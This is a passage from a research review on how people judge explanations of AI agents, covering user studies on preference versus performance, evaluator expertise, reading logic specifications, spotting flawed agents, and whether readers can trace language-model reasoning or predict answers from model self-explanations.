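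People can also rate one explanation highest but use a different one best. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) reports a highway experiment that compared a decision tree, basic text, simplified text and program code. All four described the same policy, so any difference between them came from the presentation.

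Participants watched four eight-second clips and chose the car's next sequence of actions from five options, then repeated the tasks with an explanation. The researchers estimate that people given the tree got about 1.3 more of the four questions right than people given simplified text, and 1.1 more than people given basic text.

The researchers also calculated a score that took confidence into account:

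score = Σ c₂d₂ − Σ c₁d₁

Here d is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. The subscripts 1 and 2 mean before and after the explanation, and each sum covers the four questions. Someone who goes from wrong with a confidence of 0.6 to right with a confidence of 0.8 gains 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 on that question. Someone who was right both times but whose confidence rose from 0.4 to 1 gains 0.6 without predicting better. The measure therefore mixes performance with self-report. Trees also outperformed simplified text on this measure, but the number of correct answers is clearer evidence.

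By contrast, participants rated simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree or the code. Not every rating conflicted in this way. Participants rated both kinds of text and the tree as easier to use than code, and trust did not differ significantly between any of the formats. Tambwekar and Gombolay summarise the result as a preference for text over trees, but the evidence for that preference comes mainly from one version of the text and one set of questions about usefulness.

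The tree may also have had an advantage in this test because, as with the tree in *ReShap*, people could follow its branches to an answer without understanding the strategy. Finding the same rule in a paragraph takes more searching. The test still measured something useful, but people who rated text highly may have been thinking of other uses for an explanation.

### Giving people the explanation they prefer

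If preference and performance can conflict, a system that always gives people their favourite kind of explanation could make them perform worse. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a driving simulator. Participants directed a car through a city with hidden roadblocks. At each junction, an assistant recommended a direction and explained why with a sentence, a heat map or a decision tree. About 30% of the recommendations were wrong, and participants had learnt that these came with irrelevant reasons, such as the weather.

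In the first experiment, 30 people used each kind of explanation for three journeys. They preferred sentences to heat maps and heat maps to trees. They also accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with heat maps, so the most popular kind of explanation was also useful. Trees took longest to read but led to the fewest consecutive mistakes. The result may not carry over to explanations whose errors are less obvious, because the researchers wrote every explanation by hand and an irrelevant word is probably easier to spot in a sentence than in a diagram.

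People differed despite the overall agreement. When the researchers grouped participants by their favourite explanation, they found no sign that people did best with the kind they liked most. Several of the first 17 participants performed worst with their favourite (Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay, 2023, *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study*).

For the second experiment, with 60 people, the team built a system that chose the kind of explanation at each junction. It learnt each person's preferences by asking whether they wanted more explanations of the kind they had just seen, and their performance from their wrong turns. It then combined the two:

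B = λP + (1 − λ)T

The system chose each kind of explanation with probability B = λP + (1 − λ)T, where P is the probability of choosing it based on preference alone and T is the probability based on performance alone. The weight λ depended on a neural network's prediction of where the person would turn. If the network was 90% sure the person would turn correctly, λ was 0.9 and preference counted for more. If it was 80% sure the person would turn wrongly, λ was 0.2 and performance counted for more. For someone who likes heat maps but does badly with them, P might be 0.7 and T might be 0.2. The system would then show a heat map with a probability of 0.65 in the first case and 0.30 in the second.

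Each participant tried this balanced system and one alternative. When the alternative followed preferences alone, people said more often during the drive that they wanted to see the same kind of explanation again. But they also accepted more wrong advice and took longer routes than with the balanced system. Both differences were significant, and they are the most direct evidence here that following people's stated preferences can make them perform worse.

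The balanced system did not differ significantly from one that used only sentences, and Silva and colleagues infer that it was no worse. But if the groups were equal in size, each comparison involved only about 15 people, so the same caution applies as in the chess experiment.

### Whether people will use the explanation

One could still defend ratings despite these results, because an explanation can't help people who refuse to read it. Tambwekar and Gombolay similarly argue that how usable an explanation seems affects whether people adopt the agent, while how well they understand it determines how much they benefit. One of their participants disliked the text explanation, ignored it and relied on first impressions from the video. A format that person was willing to read might have helped, but better wording would not have.

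This is a good reason to collect ratings, but a high rating is evidence that people may use an explanation, not that they will benefit from it. Even the evidence about use is indirect. After a survey that took about 18 minutes, participants in the highway study said whether they intended to use such an agent, and nobody checked whether they would still want it a month later. Tambwekar and Gombolay acknowledge that people might come to like an unfamiliar format once they got used to it.

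People may also care less about getting their favourite format than their answers suggest. In Silva's second experiment, one alternative system chose explanations purely by performance and ignored what people asked for. Participants did not rate it significantly worse than the balanced system at meeting their preferences. The researchers suspect that people were content with explanations they had not wanted as long as they were making progress.

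Getting people to follow advice can also be the wrong goal. In the nutrition study, an uninformative reason may have persuaded four out of ten people to choose a salad that the imaginary mother would dislike. A company that judged its explanations by how many customers followed the advice would have counted this as a success.

### When ratings and scores agree

Ratings and scores sometimes agree. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, people answered more prediction questions correctly with the researchers' new explanations than with an older kind, and rated the new ones higher on every measure of quality. Towers's participants rated the video highest, and it was also by far the most accurate explanation. Ratings and scores seem more likely to agree when one explanation is clearly better for the task people have in mind. When the differences are small,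 a familiar format or fluent wording may affect the ratings more.

Which explanation people favour also depends on how researchers ask. *HiBRIDGE* (2026) compared layered explanations of a robot's behaviour with simpler, flat ones. People preferred the layered version when they saw the two side by side. When they rated them separately, the averages (4.28 and 4.18) did not differ significantly, and neither version improved predictions of what the robot would do. The prediction task may have been too hard to reveal a benefit, because several actions were often plausible. Buçinca and colleagues found with their food-judging task that preferences can even reverse when people use the explanations for a different purpose.

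Ratings may become more accurate if people have to use an explanation before they judge it. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that people consistently lower their estimate of their own understanding after having to apply it. But Towers's participants answered four questions before rating each explanation and still overrated the next-action description.

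Feedback could explain the difference. The Social Security participants saw their errors before they gave their ratings, and Silva's drivers ran into a roadblock or had to take a longer route when they chose badly. In both studies, people's opinions seemed to follow how well they had done. Towers and colleagues do not mention telling participants whether they had identified the right goal. None of these teams tested the effect of feedback by giving it to one group and withholding it from another. Even if feedback does bring ratings closer to performance, people might be rating their own success, as the Social Security results suggest. Researchers would still need a comparison group to find out whether the explanation had contributed to that success.

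## How the evaluator's background changes the judgement

How clear or useful people find an explanation also depends on what they already know. Three kinds of expertise matter in studies of agents. Expertise in AI includes knowing what a Q-value is or how an agent learns from rewards. Expertise in the task comes from playing the game or doing the job, and lets people work out a sensible move for themselves. Expertise in the notation is the ability to read the form of an explanation, such as a decision tree, program code or a logical formula. A person can have any one of these without the others, so two groups without training in AI may differ greatly in how well they know the task or read the notation.

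### Two audiences for the same robots

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, compared 96 students on an AI course with 83 people who had no AI training. The scenario closely resembled that of the 2017 study of robot rationales, but the robots now had to cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. Participants watched six videos in which three robots made identical moves, all generated by a single Q-learning agent, and sometimes failed.

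The robots differed only in how they explained themselves. As in 2017, one gave reasons, another named its action and the third displayed numbers. The numbers were five Q-values, with no labels to show what they were or which actions they belonged to. Participants ranked the robots on five questions, with no ties allowed, and justified every ranking in writing. In the table, "level" means the difference was not statistically significant.

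| Question | AI students | People without AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the robot | Reasons first; actions and numbers level | Reasons and actions level; numbers last |
| Friendliness | Reasons, then actions, then numbers | Reasons, then actions, then numbers |
| Intelligence | Reasons, then numbers, then actions | All level |
| Deserving a second chance | Reasons first; actions and numbers level | Reasons and actions level; numbers last |
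| Understandability | Reasons, then actions, then numbers | Reasons and actions level; numbers last |

The students with AI training preferred reasons to bare actions on every question. People without AI training clearly did so only for friendliness, and the robot that gave reasons also made jokes, which may explain that preference. Over all five questions, the students' odds of ranking the numbers higher were about twice those of the other group, and for understandability they were almost nine times as high.

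Both groups placed what Ehsan and colleagues call unwarranted faith in the numbers. Many students took the numbers as a sign of logical, algorithmic thinking, even when they could not interpret them. Some people without AI training were impressed because the numbers were incomprehensible. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." All the robots had used the same algorithm, so the numbers were not evidence that any robot was more intelligent than the others.

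The two groups also wanted different things from an explanation. Students hoped to use the numbers to debug the robot, and a few worked out that it always took the action with the highest value. People without AI training liked the robot that named its actions because they could check that it did what it said. The students' hope had some basis, since a developer could at least see from labelled Q-values which action the agent had overrated. But nobody asked the students to find a fault, so the study does not show whether they could have used the numbers to find one.

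Another weakness of the comparison is that the groups differed in more than AI training. The students came from one university course, and the others were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The groups were similar in age and level of education, but the workers also had to report knowing nothing about programming. The students' liking for numbers could therefore come from their background in programming or mathematics, or from whatever drew them to the course. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish a cause. A comparison with students of other subjects at the same university would have removed some of these differences.

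### Checking rules written in logic

Rudin's case for readable models assumes that someone can read them. Researchers often make the same assumption about formal specifications, which are rules, written in logic, that limit what an agent may do. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested whether people could tell from such rules if an agent would stay safe and win a game. STL is signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about what must happen and when. A simple rule might be:

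G[0,30](distance to red > 1) ∧ F[0,30](at flag)

G means "always", F means "at some point" and ∧ means "and". For 30 steps, the agent must stay more than one square from any red player, and at some point it must reach the flag.

Siu and colleagues gave 62 adults maps for a game of capture the flag. The blue team won by bringing a flag back to its home area while avoiding the red players, who stood still. A specification of blue's behaviour was valid only if blue could obey it and would always win by doing so. For example, a rule that blue could obey by reaching the flag and never coming home would be invalid. For each specification, participants chose between "valid", "invalid because no path can obey it" and "invalid because blue could obey it and still lose".

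Participants were right in 45% of cases on average (13.6 out of 30), compared with the 33% expected from guessing at random among three options. However, half the specifications in the full set were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to judge specifications valid, so they were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about those that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning path and stopped when they found it. That shortcut is dangerous for anyone checking a robot, because a single losing path makes the rules unsafe.

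The specifications appeared as formulas, decision trees or English text laid out line by line. People preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole problem. Even when reading plain English, people had to think through every path the rules allowed.

People who knew more about formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, scored higher, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of 0.28). The 13 participants most familiar with these methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice. Asking the most confident person to approve a specification would therefore give an engineer little protection against mistakes.

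The researchers also reviewed papers from 2012 to 2022 that described specifications in temporal logic as interpretable. Of the 25 relevant papers, three cited social science to support the claim, and none tested it on anyone but its own authors.

In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman and colleagues asked students and researchers who knew a related notation whether one particular sequence of events obeyed a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found that these trained participants were right more often than those in their own study, who had answered a harder question. The trained participants still had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match, so training had not removed the bias.

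### Designing for people who cannot read the notation

Another solution is to hide the notation from users. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, a tool that finds clips of an agent's behaviour in answer to a user's query. The tool searches with temporal logic, which its designers thought would take laypeople too long to learn. They first let people type requests freely in trial runs, but requests such as "The Frog can jump longer" were too ambiguous for the software. In the final version, users choose a starting situation, an ending situation and any condition in between from drop-down menus, and the software turns these choices into a formula. For example, users can ask for clips in which a car starts in the top lane and ends in the bottom one.

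The best format may also depend on the reader. In Tambwekar and Gombolay's highway study, people predicted best with a decision tree. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), which appeared before that study, reports an experiment with the same number of participants and the same kinds of explanation. It found that people with little experience of computer science predicted better with simplified text than with a tree or program code. More experience shifted the advantage towards trees and code. An overall ranking of formats therefore depends partly on how many programmers are in the sample.

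### Experience of the game

Knowing the task can make an explanation less useful, especially if reading it takes time. The clearest evidence comes from the Minecraft teamwork experiment by Paleja and colleagues. Each of the 30 participants first built the house alone, and the researchers split them by building time into 17 experts and 13 novices. The participants then built it three more times with a robot that fetched materials and made parts. The robot gave no explanation, a short phrase about what it was doing, or a decision tree of its policy.

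Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with the tree or no explanation. Experts were slower with explanations than without, and slower still when the display also covered what the robot thought they were doing. Both groups tended to rate the robot with the tree higher as a teammate, although the tree had not helped either group build faster. The researchers divided the participants only after noticing two clusters in the building times, and the groups were small, so the pattern needs to be tested again. The novices were not really beginners, since the study required everyone to have played Minecraft for at least 20 hours.

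A newer experiment is consistent with the result for experts. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha had people, mostly experienced gamers, cook with an agent in the game Overcooked. The agent announced its next task to some participants but not to others. The group without announcements averaged 125 points, and those who received them averaged 114. Participants with announcements improved faster from one session to the next, but neither difference was significant. One participant who received the announcements as text did not notice them until the last session. The study had no group of inexperienced players, so it cannot show whether experience was the reason the announcements did not help.

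Zhou (2023), in *Exploring the effect of the information amount in explanation*, expected experienced gamers to benefit from detailed explanations and beginners to do better with brief ones. In the study, 42 people did a search-and-rescue task with an agent that gave brief messages in one round and detailed ones in another. A brief message might report that a rock was blocking a room and suggest moving it together. The detailed version added whether the agent could move the rock alone and how many seconds they would save by cooperating.

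Zhou found that neither the amount of detail nor gaming experience had a significant effect on scores, workload, trust or satisfaction, and there was no significant sign that experienced players needed different messages. The three groups had only 12 to 16 people each, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The published figures on participants' preferences conflict, so they don't help either. Overall, one-sixth of participants, or seven people, preferred the detailed messages, but the breakdown by experience gives half of the 16 intermediate players and 58% of the 12 experts, which is 15 people in those two groups alone.

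A person's traits may also matter less when they only watch the agent. Towers and colleagues found only a weak link between participants' traits and their accuracy at identifying goals in Ms. Pac-Man. In Paleja's study, by contrast, players had to read explanations while building, so an explanation could slow them down even if they understood it.

Direct comparisons of laypeople and specialists are harder to arrange, because specialists' real work is usually too difficult for laypeople. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) gave a real-world task to doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology, and had 104 laypeople play blackjack. Because the tasks differed, a gap between the two groups could not be attributed to expertise. The explanations used recognisable concepts, but they came from a prediction model, not an autonomous agent.

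### Who counts as a non-expert

Recruitment and screening decide what a result about non-experts refers to. These four samples could all appear in a review of how people without AI expertise respond to agents:

| Study | Ages | What participants knew |
|---|---|---|
| Ehsan and colleagues, group without AI training | Up to 25 | No reported knowledge of AI or programming |
| Singh and colleagues | 19 to 73 | Not experts in AI |
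| Paleja and colleagues, teamwork experiment | 18 to 23 | At least 20 hours of Minecraft |
| Fernandes and Sardinha | 19 to 43 | Average familiarity with video games of 8.1 out of 10 |

Singh and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, and their average age was 41. The players in Paleja's study were 20 on average. Someone designing explanations for factory workers would learn more from Singh's sample, even though both samples contain people who are not AI researchers.

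Strict screening makes a comparison clearer but narrows the population it describes. Ehsan and colleagues tested everyone's knowledge, had them rate it themselves and asked whether they had ever taken an AI class. This produced two sharply different groups but excluded everyone in between, such as an office worker who writes a little code or has read about machine learning.

Self-ratings alone are unreliable. Some of Siu's participants counted everyday arithmetic as formal logic, or thought that speaking several languages made them familiar with linguistics. The researchers read participants' descriptions of their experience and lowered some ratings. In Zhou's study, participants' reported gaming frequency had a correlation of only 0.20 with their total score, so Zhou also used their scores in a practice task to sort them into groups.

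Practice before a study can reduce differences in experience between participants. *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* used a tutorial and a three-minute trial run to get people used to a search-and-rescue game, partly to control for gaming experience. This makes the comparison fairer, but the results then describe people with some training, unlike a member of the public meeting a robot for the first time.

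Paying people for correct answers encourages care but cannot teach them a method they lack. Siu and colleagues paid $5 plus $0.67 for each correct answer, with a further $25 for the best score. Someone who always answered "valid" would have earned about $15 on average, a little more than the typical participant's $14. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) also combined tutorials with performance-based pay and acknowledges that it did not control for prior experience.

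### What training improves

Experience with logic helps people most with the simpler parts of reading it. Siu and colleagues cite Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer's study of students learning Z, another specification language. The students correctly interpreted 89% of symbols, 79% of logical implications and 63% of incomplete operations. In earlier experiments by Vinter, even computer scientists trained in Z relied on everyday reasoning shortcuts. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly, and years of experience best predicted accuracy.

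In *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tried to improve people's judgement with an exercise. Participants again had to decide whether a set of rules guaranteed that an agent would win on a grid, this time with only two options, "valid" and "invalid". Some simply answered, while others first had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the rules to answer "valid", or one losing path to answer "invalid". For one group, software rejected any path that broke the rules.

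| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, although drawing took nearly twice as long. Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure is not directly comparable with the 45% in the earlier experiment, because that experiment offered three options.

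The researchers excluded eight people who gave up, four of them from the 17 who did not have to draw. If everyone who gave up had scored 50%, the averages would have been about 59%, 63% and 66%. The exclusions may therefore have hidden part of a small benefit, but even 66% would be far too low to approve a real robot.

The exercise was also flawed because three winning paths prove only that the agent can win, and an invalid specification may allow thousands of them. When the specification was invalid, people who got the answer wrong were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They had understood the specification well enough to follow it but had not found the path that led to defeat.

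The evidence suggests that training helps people recognise symbols and check a particular case. It does much less to stop them approving rules that allow failure, and experienced people may be just as confident when they are wrong. AI students make a similar mistake when they trust numbers they cannot interpret.

Practice at finding failures might help more. One of Hurley's participants imagined that the robot wanted to get caught, then checked whether the rules would let it. Both teams suggest learning from auditors, lawyers and others whose work involves finding cases that rules don't cover, but neither has tested such training yet.

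## Whether people can tell a true explanation from a plausible one

To test whether people notice that an explanation is false, researchers need a case where they know the truth and participants don't. They can plant a flaw in an agent, damage it by a controlled amount, or change its input and record how its behavior changes.

The difficulty of the test depends on the kind of false explanation. Suppose people watch the corridor robot that never learnt to look for the key:

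| Explanation | Status | How a viewer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm jumping to the next log." | Irrelevant | Look at the scene |
| "I'm going back for the key." | Relevant but false | Watch the robot with the key moved |
| "I go left until I hold a key." | True | Watch the robot with the key moved |

Anyone can reject the remark about the log, which is why the random rationales in the Frogger study were easy to beat. The false remark about the key is harder to reject because it fits everything the viewer has seen.

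*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) describes the easy kind of test. People watched a clip of an agent playing Pac-Man, looked at three frames of saliency maps and judged whether the maps represented the clip. In half of the 20 trials, the maps came from a different clip, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants could generally link maps to scenes, which shows that they could read the maps, but they never had to reject a map that belonged to the right clip but highlighted the wrong objects.

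### A Breakout agent that copied the answers

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) describes two agents trained to copy an expert program's moves in Breakout. One could cheat, because a row of pixels added at the top of its screen encoded the expert's most likely next move. The other agent's extra pixels were random, so it had to attend to the game. Both agents scored at least as well as people, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play.

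Thirty-one students without expertise in AI watched videos of both agents, first without saliency maps and then with them. Each time, they said which agent had the more robust strategy:

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that attended to the game | 11 (35%) | 18 (58%) |
| The agent that used the hints | 15 (48%) | 8 (26%) |
| Can't tell | 5 (16%) | 5 (16%) |

The maps also changed what people thought the cheating agent relied on. Without maps, 21 of the 31 said it relied mainly on the ball, while with maps, 21 said it relied on the hint pixels. Only 18 people chose the other agent as more robust, so at least three recognized that the cheating agent used the hint pixels without concluding that its strategy was fragile.

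This is encouraging but modest evidence. Of the 26 people who chose an agent after seeing the maps, 18 chose correctly, and random guessing would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. Everyone also saw the plain videos first, and no group watched them twice without maps, so some of the improvement could have come from a second look. The flaw was easy to recognise once the map revealed it, because human players don't win at Breakout by watching dots along the top of the screen. The experiment suggests that an accurate map can expose such a flaw, but nobody saw an inaccurate map, so it can't show whether people would have noticed one.

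### A Space Invaders agent that could not see its ship

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021), one group received misleading explanations. The researchers trained a Space Invaders agent with its own ship hidden from it. After 160 million game steps, the agent played well enough that this flaw was hard to spot.

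The 60 participants were not experts in machine learning. About half were undergraduates, and the rest came from the local community. They played the game for five minutes, then watched a full game by the flawed agent and another by a normal one. The researchers told them that one agent's sensors were malfunctioning and asked them to identify that agent and say whether it was failing to detect the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Someone guessing at random would get both right 12.5% of the time.

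Participants then studied 20 scenes, ten from each agent. Each scene appeared beside a second picture in which the agent would act differently, with the differences highlighted. Half the participants saw pictures drawn by a neural network, which keeps the parts of the scene that don't affect the agent's choice and redraws the rest to suit a different action. The flawed agent's choices never depended on where its ship was, so the ship stayed in the same place in every picture.

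The other half saw real frames from the game. For each scene, software searched 25 million stored frames for one that the agent represented similarly but responded to with a different action. These frames often differed from the original scene in many ways, including the ship's position, so a viewer could easily conclude that the agent had acted differently because its ship had moved.

| Result | Drawn pictures | Real frames |
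|---|---|---|
| Identified the flawed agent from the videos | 17 of 30 (57%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Identified it after the explanations | 27 of 30 (90%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Named the exact flaw from the videos | 0% | 0% |
| Named the exact flaw after the explanations | 60% | 17% |

The improvement with drawn pictures was highly significant. The decline with real frames was not significant, although one passage of the paper contradicts its figures by reporting a significant improvement for both groups. Nobody named the exact flaw from the videos, whereas guessing would have given seven or eight correct answers among 60 people. The agent's play seems to have led people to the wrong flaw. One participant had assumed that the agent couldn't see the barriers, because they were damaged on the ship's side.

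The real frames accurately recorded moments when the agent had acted differently, but they misled people by suggesting a cause. The drawn pictures had blurred areas and sometimes lost small objects such as bullets, and people in a separate test rated them less realistic than real frames (4.00 compared with 4.97 on a six-point scale). Yet they correctly represented the one fact that mattered. Checking whether each picture could occur in the game would have favoured the real frames, even though they were the less useful explanation.

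All 60 participants said the explanations were useful, including those who saw the misleading frames. Some people in that group noticed a problem. The number who couldn't tell which agent was flawed rose from two to seven, and several people said the pictures confused them. Confusion is a useful warning, but nine people still picked the wrong agent.

Participants had more help than a buyer testing a real product would have. They knew that one agent was faulty, had a list of four possible flaws, and before answering again saw a chart of what they had said each agent paid attention to. The method may work on other agents with this flaw. *GANterfactual-RL* shows pictures from a newer method for a Space Invaders agent that cannot see its ship. The ship also stays in place in those pictures, but these examples involved no participants.

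### Ranking damaged agents

Damaging an agent by different amounts allows a finer test than planting a flaw, which gives only a yes-or-no result. In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play a larger form of noughts and crosses, in which a player needs four in a row on a nine-by-four board. They then made five "mutants" by adding random noise to one layer of the agent's neural network. They had every pair of agents play 1,000 games to establish the true ranking.

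Ten people with varied backgrounds, including art, finance and engineering, each had up to two hours to rank the six agents from best to worst. Two had studied computer science, so not all were strictly lay people. The participants could watch any two agents play and consult three charts of the scores that an agent gave to each square. The agent chose its moves from these scores, so the charts accurately showed part of how it decided.

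Two people produced a perfect ranking. On average, participants put 2.9 of the six agents in exactly the right place, while a random order would get one right. The researchers also added up how many places each agent was from its true rank. A perfect ranking scores 0. For n agents, the expected score of a random ranking is:

(n² − 1) / 3 = (36 − 1) / 3 = 11.7

Participants averaged 3.8. Seven of the ten correctly placed the best agent, and seven correctly placed the worst. The two in the middle were much harder to place, which is unsurprising because the third-best agent beat the fourth-best in only 526 of their 1,000 games.

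People could tell the agents apart, but the explanations may have contributed little. The study had no group without charts, and everyone could see who won. The four people who watched many games quickly, including both who ranked the agents perfectly, did better than the five who studied fewer games in depth. One of the perfect rankers watched 34 games and saw the best agent lose to the worst once, but could discount that result after seeing the best agent beat the worst four times. The other reported using the charts to separate the two middle agents, because one agent's decisions "made a lot of sense".

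Dodge and colleagues use the term "explanation resolution" for the smallest difference that an explanation lets people detect. The idea is useful for comparing explanations, as long as researchers also measure what people can detect without one. The team acknowledges a drawback of random noise. It may imitate random errors well, but a trained agent is more likely to have a systematic error, such as relying on the wrong cue.

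A structured routine may help people find faults. *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI* (Dodge, 2022) summarises an experiment in which all participants received the same explanations, but some also followed a review process adapted from the US Army, repeatedly considering what happened, why, and what could be better. They found 23% of ten known faults on average, compared with 8% for the others. They also submitted twice as many problem reports, which would raise their chances of finding a fault by luck. The extra reports cannot fully explain the difference, though, because a larger share of them was correct (18% compared with 12%). Even with the process, participants missed most of the faults, and most of their reports were wrong.

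### The stories people add to heat maps

Saliency maps can lead to the same mistake as Olson's real frames, because viewers have to supply the reasons themselves. Atrey and colleagues tested whether such reasons were correct. They used no lay participants and instead examined reasons given by researchers, who should be better than most people at interpreting the maps.

Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims from 11 papers, and 40 of them proposed what the agent had learnt, not just what it was attending to. One untestable claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects the saliency map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learnt about them and what behaviour should result. Researchers can then change the game and see whether the prediction holds.

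Besides the Breakout claim about aiming for gaps in the wall, the researchers tested two claims about Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The maps almost always highlighted the on-screen score, which suggested that the agent used it to guide its route. The researchers froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, while the highlighting stayed much the same. So the map correctly showed that the score display mattered, but a viewer could not have learnt from it how the agent used the score or which changes would do the most harm.

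The team came up with the other explanation themselves while watching the maps, which seemed to highlight enemies more when they came close, as one would expect if the agent had learnt to avoid them. They measured the distance and highlighting of five enemies over 1,000 frames and found no consistent relationship. When they changed the enemies' positions, distance had almost no effect on the highlighting.

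The maps were no evidence that the agent watched nearby enemies, though it may still have done so. People who study saliency maps professionally, and who were looking for misleading ones, had seen a pattern that was not there. Lay viewers would probably be misled at least as easily. The tests covered one type of agent in two games, so they cannot establish how often such interpretations are wrong.

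An explanation is easier to check when the right answer is already known, as a study by Greydanus and colleagues illustrates. Their students could correctly infer from the maps that an agent was using the hint pixels, and the researchers could confirm this because they had planted the pixels. The researchers also interpret maps of a Pong agent that barely attends to the ball, and infer that it has memorised a sequence of moves that beats one predictable opponent. That may be true, but testing it would require making the opponent less predictable.

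### Which sentence led to the next

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the text reads like a record of how they got there. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers could tell which sentences in this text had influenced later ones.

To establish the truth, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the next sentence again. In symbols, sentence c influences sentence t if:

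M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c)

M is the model's next sentence, q is the question, and the sign between the two sides means they differ in meaning. The model always chose its most probable words, so chance could not cause a difference. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were, and the researchers used only clear cases. They checked 200 of these ratings by hand and agreed with all of them.

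The 80 participants were native English speakers with university degrees, recruited through Prolific. Each answered the same 50 questions, based on two models' reasoning about school mathematics problems. The models were DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3. For each question, participants saw a target sentence and four earlier ones, exactly one of which had influenced it. They also saw how the target would have begun if that sentence had been missing. Participants with high scores received bonuses.

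People scored 29.0% on average, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Spending more time did not help, and neither did a scientific background or familiarity with such texts. Scores differed widely between the models. People scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing, so their interpretation of Qwen-3's texts tended to lead them away from the right answer.

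People often agreed on the wrong sentence. On 25 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right 40% of the time. Levy and colleagues call this consensus a "shared illusion". That description is a little too strong. Across the whole test, the most popular answer to each question was also right about 40% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the popular answers carried some information, though far too little to rely on.

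One question shows why the task is so hard. A runner does three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model starts its next sentence differently. A sensible reader would choose the earlier sentence that gives the distance, but the model can still get the distance from the original problem when that sentence is gone.

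The example also shows two limits of the test. Deleting one sentence at a time misses any fact that the text states twice, since the model can use the other copy. And the test covers only the next sentence, not the final answer, so a reader who thinks the distance mattered to the answer earns no point, though they are surely right. The low scores are therefore good evidence that people cannot reconstruct how the model produced the text, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand why it gave its answer.

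### Predicting answers to changed questions

Another way to test a model's explanation of its own answer is to ask it a related question and check whether the new answer fits the explanation. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, its explanation was misleading.

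In one example, GPT-4 said it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said pork belly would not be hard to find. The first explanation was coherent and gave relevant facts, so a reader had no reason to doubt it before seeing the second answer.

For each explanation, language models wrote up to ten related questions. Readers then decided whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, and the researchers discarded questions for which it did not. The main score is:

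precision = matching answers / questions that the explanation settles

If an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers to six of ten questions, and five of those predictions are correct, its precision is 5/6, or 83%. A separate score, generality, measures how varied the predictable questions are, since an explanation could be precise but apply only to a handful of nearly identical questions. The two scores were essentially unrelated.

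The researchers tested explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, written either before the answer or after it. People predicted the answers in one part of the experiment, and GPT-4 stood in for them in the other:

| Task | Who made the predictions | GPT-3.5's explanations | GPT-4's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about facts | People | 77% | 81% to 84% |
| Choosing the better of two replies | GPT-4 | 85% to 86% | 92% to 93% |

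Random guessing would be right half the time on either task. Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged each question. The workers had passed a qualification test and could ask the researchers for help, so they were more like trained raters than ordinary users.

The second row is weak evidence about people. GPT-4 agreed with human readers about as much as they agreed with one another, which on this task was very little. In half of the comparisons, GPT-4 was also predicting its own answers, which may be easier for it than for a person.

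The experiment did not measure how well people would predict without an explanation, so even the human result lacks a needed comparison. The models answered about 76% of the original factual questions correctly, so a reader who knew the facts and expected the model to know them too might have scored nearly as well as one who read the explanations.

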